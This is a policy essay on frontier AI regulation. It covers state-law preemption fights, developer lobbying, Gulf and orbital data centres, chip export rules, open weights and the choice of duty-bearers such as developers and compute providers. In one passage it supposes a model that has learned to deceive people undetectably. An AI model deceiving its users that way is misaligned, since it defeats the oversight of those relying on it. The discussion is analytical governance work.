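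The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun, and moved their start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A company that sells hiring software therefore gained at least sixteen months. A developer that sells only a general-purpose model gained very little, since the Commission's power to fine it began on 2 August as planned. Companies that build or use high-risk systems, many of them European, benefited more from the delay than large AI companies did, though it is often described as a victory for the latter.

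### The attempt to override state laws

American developers and their trade groups have also tried to replace state AI laws with a single national rule. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

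President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, and states continued to pass new ones, so Issue One overstates the order when it calls it a moratorium. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

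Colorado partly gave way after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the AI law it passed in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump's order, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that was under way.

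In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. But a policy statement is an agency's reading of the law, and a court could reject it.

Meanwhile two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, were working on a compromise. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that SB 53 uses. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children and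 regulate the people who use AI.

The bill resembles a bargain that some safety advocates had favoured. In *A deal not worth making*, an October 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, editor Shakeel Hashim rejected a broad ban on state laws but suggested accepting a narrow one in return for federal rules on the same subjects. He agreed that it was worth trying to pass something soon. However, he argued that safety advocates need not concede much, because voters wanted regulation and supporters of a moratorium had failed to win even 50 votes in the Senate.

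Hashim's advice looks better after the election. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in place. Illinois could keep its yearly audits even if Congress required less. Developers would get a national minimum but not the single set of rules many wanted.

The industry's main argument for a single set of rules is cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which he assumed rather than measured. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also warned on 1 December that some services might withdraw from states with difficult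 rules. Such withdrawals are more plausible for small companies than for frontier developers, which could afford to file a few more reports.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, so the three states' frontier laws still stood. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but describes the timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

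### Why would a developer ask for regulation?

Some developers have asked for binding rules, and others have changed their positions. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported, it called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others.

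Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept such evaluators too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Infobae reported that on 29 September all three companies joined Google, Nvidia and xAI in an agreement at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. The agreement is voluntary, although OpenAI had requested mandatory rules three weeks earlier.

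Stigler's theory is one explanation for such requests. Suppose compliance costs $30 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue but 30% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million. The established company could gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on compliance.

This explanation fits a licensing system better than it fits SB 53. Most of the Californian duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the same $30 million would be at most 6% of that revenue. Start-ups pay little or nothing until they grow. Established developers could still use the law against a large rival with weaker safety practices, but a good safety law should also raise a careless rival's costs.

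Developers may instead want predictability. A company planning to spend billions on a model has good reason to want to know in advance what could stop its release. In June 2026, after the government restricted Anthropic's models and managed the release of one of OpenAI's, executives who had welcomed Trump's promise of deregulation began asking for formal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation, now it wants the rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these executives considered Trump's improvised approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

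Executives who warn about dangerous AI may also believe what they say. A developer that wanted to spend more time on safety might fear that competitors would overtake it, and a law binding all of them would remove that fear. Sincere and self-interested executives would favor the same policy in this case, so a public call for regulation is weak evidence of either motive.

The motives predict different behavior when a rule burdens the companies that support it. A developer seeking protection from smaller competitors should oppose exemptions for them. A developer that mainly wants predictability should prefer one strict national law to a floor that lets every state add to it. A developer mainly concerned with safety should accept the floor when the alternative is weaker protection. Companies' positions on the revised FRONTIER Act are therefore a useful test of their motives, if they state them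 before they know whether the bill will pass.

Private lobbying would be even more revealing. If a developer publicly demands audits while its lobbyists ask legislators to make them optional, the public demand deserves little credit. This is hard to check in the United States because lobbying filings do not record the changes a company requested. Requiring companies to disclose their proposed amendments would cost very little and would help voters judge the companies.

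Donations are easier to see but can mislead about a company's position. In 2026, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gave $25 million to a network that wants light regulation, while OpenAI called for mandatory rules. He gave his own money, so the donation does not prove that the company was insincere, but it gives legislators a reason to ask OpenAI which bill it supports.

### Lobbying compared with moving

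Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and its share of Public First Action's funds total about $46 million. By the earlier estimate, moving its staff to an allied country would cost at least $500 million even if the US government agreed. If the government opposed the move, the cost would be tens or hundreds of billions.

Nearly all the current frontier laws are market-triggered, so a developer could gain from lobbying to change them even when it would gain nothing by moving.

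Developers have had more success removing particular duties than stopping regulation altogether. SB 53 has no shutdown duty or compulsory audit, and New York cut its maximum penalties before its law took effect. But California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier laws, and the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to lobbying, because governors and legislators had their own reasons for many of these decisions.

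A company can also reverse its lobbying much more easily than a move. OpenAI could switch from opposing a Californian bill to requesting a national law without closing an office, whereas a developer that regretted moving abroad would have to rebuild its business at home. The political damage from lobbying may last longer than the lobbying position itself. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores kept him out of Congress, but it also mobilised supporters of stricter rules and turned some OpenAI employees against donations by the company's president.

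When a developer lobbies successfully for a weaker law, its competitors usually benefit too, because the law also covers them. Each developer therefore has an incentive to let others pay for the lobbying, which helps explain why companies work through trade groups and shared political committees. When developers want different laws, as Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors do, they can spend tens of millions of dollars cancelling out each other's influence.

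## If the firms stay, what can still shift abroad?

A developer that keeps its headquarters in San Francisco can still put computers in Abu Dhabi or lose customers to a company in Hangzhou. People call both "flight", but the legal consequences differ. When OpenAI runs a model in Abu Dhabi, American law still covers the company, and only some equipment is under another government. If a customer is displaced from OpenAI to DeepSeek, the model then comes from a company that American law may barely reach.

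### Data centres in the Gulf

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, one of the biggest AI building projects outside the United States, is planned to have up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts were due this year and that everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

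Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, which the crown prince chairs. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns 51%, and the oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of the other 49% on 1 November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain and xAI plan a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom, xAI's first outside the United States. Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI in January, according to Observer's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), so the Saudi state is both an investor in xAI and its partner in the data centre.

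Electricity explains these choices better than safety law does. Projects with a combined 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the lines and much of the demand together. One $6.1 billion project there will use solar panels and batteries to supply a gigawatt around the clock from 2027. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about the AI race, quotes Anthropic's warning to the US government in March 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" because of a shortage of power.

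The US government decides how many advanced chips reach the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). Humain expects to run about 6,000 of Nvidia's current chips on 14 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use roughly 80 megawatts, less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, so G42 would need further approvals to fill even that part of the site.

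The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports that G42's chief executive told Bloomberg the company had installed safeguards against diversion of the chips and unauthorised remote access. These conditions concern who gets the computing power and barely address how safe the models are.

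The terms can also change quickly. In July 2026, Washington made it easier for the UAE to obtain American chips, according to Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*. In November, Washington added a new licence requirement for the country.

### Training abroad or running models abroad

Most of the announced uses involve running finished models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said the full campus could serve about half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). xAI intends to offer its Grok models across Saudi Arabia. Luma AI, a Californian maker of video models, chose the kingdom as a global centre for running them, its chief executive said in Semafor's *Video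 AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*.

The same chips could train a model, though. Humain plans to put 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips into 70 megawatts. At that ratio, a 200-megawatt site would hold about 60,000, enough for a large training run. Humain has set aside 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client's "advanced AI workloads", according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That phrase may or may not refer to training, and the deal is not final.

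War has made large training runs in the Gulf less likely. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials now expect to spread the campus over several sites, some underground, with air defences. The National points out that big training runs work best when the chips are close together. A company can, however, run copies of a finished model at many separate sites without much trouble.

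If enough chips reached Abu Dhabi, OpenAI could train there to avoid needing a permit for training on American soil. It would still need a permit if Congress required one of any company selling the model to Americans.

Enforcement is harder abroad even when the law clearly applies. Emirati police can enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi, question its staff and seize its machines, but an American inspector needs the UAE's consent to go in. American courts can order OpenAI or Oracle to hand over records, and a 2018 federal law makes clear that American cloud companies must produce data they hold abroad. An official in Washington could therefore examine a developer's records but might struggle to check them against the machines. The host government also has physical access to the computers that hold the model's weights. Encryption makes the weights harder to copy, but a state that controls the building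 has more opportunities to try than an ordinary thief.

### Chinese developers in other people's data centres

Chinese companies also use computers abroad, mainly because American law keeps the best chips out of China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the law restricted shipments to China and to Chinese companies elsewhere, but that those companies could rent the chips in foreign data centres. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia's data centres had recently grown by around three gigawatts, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed a lot of that growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

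The November 2026 US rule on rented computing is meant to close this route. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A frontier training run needs tens of thousands. A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among linked sites or by hiring a company elsewhere to train the model, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume that it will exceed the limit.

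The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. A data centre in Johor that bought them for Malaysian banks would need American permission before it gave a Chinese developer more computing power than the limit allows, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS will consider applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports, and the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

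It is too early to know how well the rule will work, since operators have 90 days to get licences for existing customers. The rule identifies those customers by where they are headquartered, so a Chinese developer gains nothing by renting in Brazil instead of Malaysia. A safety law could use the same test to cover a domestic developer's work in any country.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put data centres in space, where sunlight is almost constant and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and ran a small language model on it. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. The engineering is difficult because heat escapes slowly in a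 vacuum, radiation damages chips and repairs are very expensive. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model in orbit.

A data centre on a satellite would also be under a state's jurisdiction, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. Under a 1975 convention, only a state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it can register the object. If several states qualify, they must agree which of them registers it. The 1967 treaty also requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. If SpaceX launched a data centre from Florida, the satellite would normally go on the American register.

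A developer might look for a lenient state to procure the launch and register the satellite, much as shipowners chose Panama. But an American company needs an American licence wherever it launches from, and the chips may need an export licence too. Police can arrest the satellite's operators and shut down its ground stations, though they can't raid the satellite itself. Moving to orbit could therefore make inspections harder, but the developer would still be subject to its home state's laws.

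### Would strict rules hand the lead to rivals?

Many legislators worry more about displacement than about foreign data centres. They fear that a strict law would make the country lose its lead, and with it sales, military advantages and influence over how AI is built worldwide. On this view, a government should regulate only once its companies have a secure lead. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument to Congress in 2023, warning that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries.

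Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer despite the risks of hurrying.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. On a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a common mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 points to 1.6 during 2024. American investors spent more than ten times as much on AI as Chinese investors that year. Abiri explains that knowledge spreads through published models, stolen data and researchers who change jobs, and that training keeps getting cheaper.

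These figures probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. Once two models can answer nearly every question on a test, their scores will be close even if one is much more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and measures the gap in months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Every model at the frontier of the index in that period was American. The nearest foreign competitors are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. France's Mistral is further behind.

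Abiri can argue that a seven-month lead is too short to justify giving up safety rules, but an opponent can argue that the rules would erase so short a lead. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead and a new law holds back each of its models for six months of tests. If its Chinese rival continues at the same pace, the lead in released models shrinks to one month. It need not shrink further, because the developer can build its next model while officials test the last one. The American government could also still use the unreleased model, and the rival might slow down, since it learns partly from the models that others release. But if the law banned training for a year, the American developer could end up five months behind.

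How much a rule slows a developer therefore matters more than whether a rule exists. Abiri argues that clear rules can even speed companies up by reducing uncertainty. That is plausible for published safety frameworks and incident reports, which cost a frontier developer a tiny share of its revenue. It is much less plausible for a licence that takes months to obtain, so his argument is stronger against opponents of today's laws than against opponents of a long pause.

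Abiri argues that a country that hurries also spreads dangerous abilities to its enemies through leaks, theft and ordinary sales. He worries first about cyberattacks and disinformation, later about biological weapons, and eventually about systems that nobody can control. This is a good reason not to assume that moving faster makes a country safer. But it doesn't settle what a government should do if it believes a less careful rival will build the same system anyway, because the country would then face the danger without having the lead if it slowed down.

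The belief that a rival regulates lightly also needs evidence. Abiri notes that China's 2023 rules for public AI services kept security assessments but dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, a change some scholars connect to the AI race. Each government can cite the other's leniency to justify its own, and only joint rules would remove that justification.

Displacement also depends on which companies a law covers. If a testing requirement applies to every company that sells in the United States, American developers can lose business to untested rivals only in foreign markets. If it applies only to companies headquartered in the United States, those companies would be at a disadvantage in their home market as well.

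### Open weights

Neither kind of rule works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable in June 2026 because it ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Those people can keep running the old version, leave out any separate safety filter and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

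A model can become public without the company intending it. In March 2023 Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online shortly after the company began sharing it with researchers, and other people soon built new models from it.

A law can punish a developer for publishing a dangerous model, but that doesn't control how other people use their copies. Suppose DeepSeek puts a model online and a hospital in Ohio runs it on its own server. DeepSeek may have no sales or staff in the United States, and it doesn't know the hospital is using its model. American law can regulate the hospital, or an American cloud company that offers the same model to thousands of customers. A criminal group that runs a copy in private is much harder to find.

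Limits on chips don't solve this problem either, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. The November rule allows a Chinese company to rent about 750 of them without a licence. Chip controls can delay the next model and limit how many people use the current one at once, but they can't stop a small group with money from running a published model.

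Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its estimate for Chinese models, most of which are open, was longer, at seven months, partly because it leaves out open models from other countries, such as Meta's. Both figures are averages over general ability, so a particular skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, could reach an open model sooner or later. In Anthropic's own comparison in June 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses that had led Washington to withdraw Fable.

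### Which shifts would defeat a safety law?

A shift defeats a law if the harm the law was meant to prevent becomes about as likely as it was before the law passed. Whether that happens depends on what triggers the law and where the harm would occur.

| Shift | Law it could defeat | Law it would only weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a host state or in orbit | A permit for training on home territory | Duties on the developer or on anyone who sells the model, though inspection gets harder |
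| Running finished models in a host state | A rule that applies only to data centres at home | Duties on anyone who serves customers at home |
| Customers moving to a foreign developer that keeps its weights secret | A rule for home developers only, if the rival can sell freely at home | A rule for everyone who sells there; the rival's foreign sales remain outside it |
| People anywhere running published weights | A ban meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands | Duties on hospitals, banks and cloud companies that use or offer the model |

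Legislators can deal with the first two shifts by choosing a better trigger for the law, and can add duties for compute providers where they need information about the hardware. Customers who move abroad are a larger problem if the danger crosses borders. A Californian law can protect Californians from a bad medical chatbot even if Brazilians use a worse one, but not from a pandemic started with the help of a model in Brazil.

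Published weights are the hardest case, because one developer in one country can make an ability available everywhere. Even then, a law that holds back the most capable models can give people time to prepare. If an American model can break into banking software five months before an open model can, banks have five months to fix the software, provided that someone gives them early access to the model or tells them what to fix. Five months would help much less against a new biological weapon, since developing a vaccine and getting it to most of the population usually takes longer.

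## Which actors should a national law bind?

A national law on frontier AI could impose duties on the company that develops a model, the businesses that use it, the owner of the data centre, the chip maker, or the people who run or finance the developer. If legislators choose badly, the law will bind someone who can't prevent the harm, or who can escape the duties by setting up a new company.

### Five tests for a duty-bearer

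The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. For frontier AI, legislators can turn that idea into five questions about a possible duty-bearer:

- Can it control the risk, for instance by delaying a release?
- Does it have the information to judge how dangerous a model is?
- Can it pay for precautions and for damage? A company with $1 million has no more to lose from a $1 billion claim than from a $1 million one.
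- Are there few enough of them for officials to supervise?
- Would it struggle to leave, or to reorganise itself so that the law no longer applied?

| Candidate | Control | Information | Money | Number | Hard to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, as a company | Most of it | The best available | Usually enough | About a dozen | Yes, if the law covers its whole corporate group |
| Business that uses a model | Its own use only | Little about the model | Varies | Millions | Yes |
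| Compute provider | Can cut off computing | Who uses how much | Plenty | Few at frontier scale | Partly, since customers can go elsewhere |
| Chip maker | Only before the sale | Who buys | Plenty | Very few | Yes |
| Officers of the developer | Most of it | Good | Too little for large claims, but they can go to prison | A few per company | Partly |
| Investors | Rarely any | Little | Often plenty | Many, and they change | No, they can sell |

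### The developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for putting the duties on large developers. They compare a developer to a bank. Regulators supervise the whole bank because bad management can make its products risky overnight, whereas they approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A frontier developer keeps changing its models after release and uses some of them to build or monitor others, so one fault can spread through everything it makes.

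Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or the directors could quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. A rule about the properties of models would cover none of these. It could also fail to cover a danger that comes from using two models together, such as a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

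Binding the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, and requiring a full safety report for every small change makes little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found at regular intervals, and big decisions when it makes them.

One proposal's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal estimates that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for a small regulator to know well.

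A developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators check whether the same people control several companies, and courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company that exists only on paper. Several new subsidiaries would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers. This answer is convincing if the statute includes a test of control. Without one, a regulator would have to rely on judges, who usually treat companies as legally separate.

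A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would then be inadequate on its own and that they have no very good answer. They put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure than in strict limits on who may possess powerful models, because such limits would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They still expect the newest dangers to appear first at the companies with the most advanced systems.

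### The model as a trigger

Model-based regulation places duties on developers whose models have certain properties. The usual property is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, so the duties can apply early. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research has shown that models become especially dangerous at the thresholds legislators have chosen.

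Training compute has also become a worse guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Giving such a model more computing time for each question improves its answers without further training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047.

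Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers may be running short of good text and turning to other methods, such as reasoning and training on text that other models wrote. If this trend continued, a threshold designed around pretraining would miss some of the most capable models. More companies might also reach the frontier, because they would no longer need the largest stock of chips.

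DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows how far a capable model can fall below the thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active weight and each token, or small piece of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained V3 using a third of the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations and about a thirtieth of the American states' 10^26. Within months of o1's release, DeepSeek had used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model similar to o1.

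Caputo's forecast about the industry has been less accurate so far. About a dozen companies still train frontier models, and Anthropic's huge computing contracts suggest that scale still matters a lot. But a developer can use that computing for experiments, generating training data and answering customers, as well as for one long training run. A company's total spending may therefore identify the frontier better than the size of any single run, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's kind of trigger.

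Instead of relying on proxies, a law could cover any model that can, for example, help build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring legal duties. Officials get much of their information from developers' own tests, so such a law could leave them less informed.

### How current laws choose

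Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission can't evaluate every model. He also asked whether models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would count as general-purpose. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission has since suggested a minimum of about 10^23 operations, which GPT-3 exceeds and GPT-2 does not.

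California, New York and Illinois set thresholds for both the model and the company. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (DLA Piper, 2025). Most duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue "in excess of five hundred million dollars in the preceding calendar year" (New York State Legislature). New York's original act instead set a threshold for the cost of computing (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

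These laws partly address the objection about new training methods. New York and Illinois count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put this later work at 10–20% of training compute by 2025, up from about 1%. Recital 111 of the EU's Act also counts the computing used to generate training data. The state definitions don't mention generated data, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether to include it. Neither the EU nor the states count the computing a model uses to answer customers.

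Another gap concerns small models made from large ones. An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the final definition has no such clause. A developer could keep its largest model for internal use and sell a distilled one that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It would still have duties for the large model but would not have to publish a report on the one its customers used.

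Over time, the thresholds will probably cover too many models rather than too few. Only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test keeps the number of companies with heavy duties much lower. The New York and Illinois regulators must recommend changes to their laws in yearly reports, but only legislators can adopt those changes.

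Revenue is a good measure of a company's ability to pay but a poor measure of the danger it poses. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which prevents the simplest form of evasion. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. If Google put a frontier project into a new subsidiary with no sales, Google's revenue would still count. But a start-up in which Google held only a minority stake would probably not be its affiliate.

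A start-up can raise billions of dollars while earning almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. If such a company used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, it would count as a frontier developer but, with so little revenue, not as a large one. It would have to report serious incidents but not publish a safety framework. In New York, even the duty to report would have little force, because the main penalty clause covers only large developers.

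The states could close this gap by applying the main duties to any frontier developer that has $500 million in revenue or spends $1 billion a year on AI development. That would still exempt ordinary start-ups. Counting planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition does, would also cover fast-growing developers sooner, since they can become important long before their previous year's revenue reflects it.

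### Businesses that use a model

When the harm depends on how a model is used, as with a bad diagnosis or an unfair loan decision, the law should place the duty on the hospital or bank using it. The hospital or bank knows what it is using the model for, can't easily leave the country, and may be the only party a regulator can reach when the model's weights are public.

A law that binds the organizations using a model, such as hospitals, is poorly suited to dangers that arise inside the model. If a model has learned to deceive people, a hospital using it will usually have no way to find out. If the hospital did find out, it could stop using the model but couldn't repair it.

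Rules on use can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have applied to a company that only advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. A narrower law could avoid that result, but officials would still have to supervise far more businesses than there are developers.

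### Compute providers

Compute providers can see some of what developers do without relying on the developers' own reports. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for them:

- As securers, they protect model weights and training secrets from theft.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether a customer is, for example, training a very large model.
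- As enforcers, they refuse or cut off computing for a customer that breaks the rules.

Airlines already check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding on behalf of governments. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to have similar duties. These would supplement the developer's own duties rather than replace them, because a compute provider can't make a model safe.

Providers could do much of this with information they already collect for billing and maintenance. They can probably tell from it whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used. To learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, they would also need access to the customer's code and data, or new methods that let the customer prove such facts without revealing the rest.

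This limit also protects most customers' privacy, because only very large jobs are relevant. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A customer with 30,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about three months, while one with 750 would need more than ten years. A provider could therefore ignore nearly all its customers. Heim and colleagues add that the rest are companies, which have fewer privacy rights than individuals under laws such as the EU's data protection regulation. But companies have trade secrets, and foreign governments may distrust an American provider that reports on its customers. A law should therefore limit routine reports to identity, quantity and type of work, and require a legal order for anything more.

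A developer could split a training run among ten providers so that none of them saw a job above the threshold. A regulator could detect this only by combining the providers' records. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that making the methods robust against evasion needs more research.

Caputo suggests that providers could also report when a customer uses far more computing to run a model than its developer used to train it. Popular chatbots could exceed that threshold just by handling ordinary conversations, so he would exempt authorised and trusted users. The remaining reports might reveal someone using a modest model for an unusually demanding and possibly dangerous task. But providers would have to learn more about what their customers were doing, and Caputo concedes that a dangerous task might not need an unusual amount of computing.

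Many compute providers have a financial interest in the developers they would police, as Amazon does in Anthropic, and Google supplies computing power to its own AI teams. Heim and colleagues would not exempt a company's internal use, so Google's data centre business would have to keep records on Google DeepMind as it would on any customer, though Google would still not be impartial.

Conflicts of interest could make a cloud provider too reluctant or too eager to report a developer. Amazon had a reason to protect its investment in Anthropic, yet it reported the flaw that led to the June order against Fable. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and another provider in its position might be too quick to report a rival. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed addresses a similar conflict in audits by barring an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other.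 Few of the largest cloud companies could meet that standard. It is safer to make providers keep records and let officials decide when to cut off a developer, except in an emergency.

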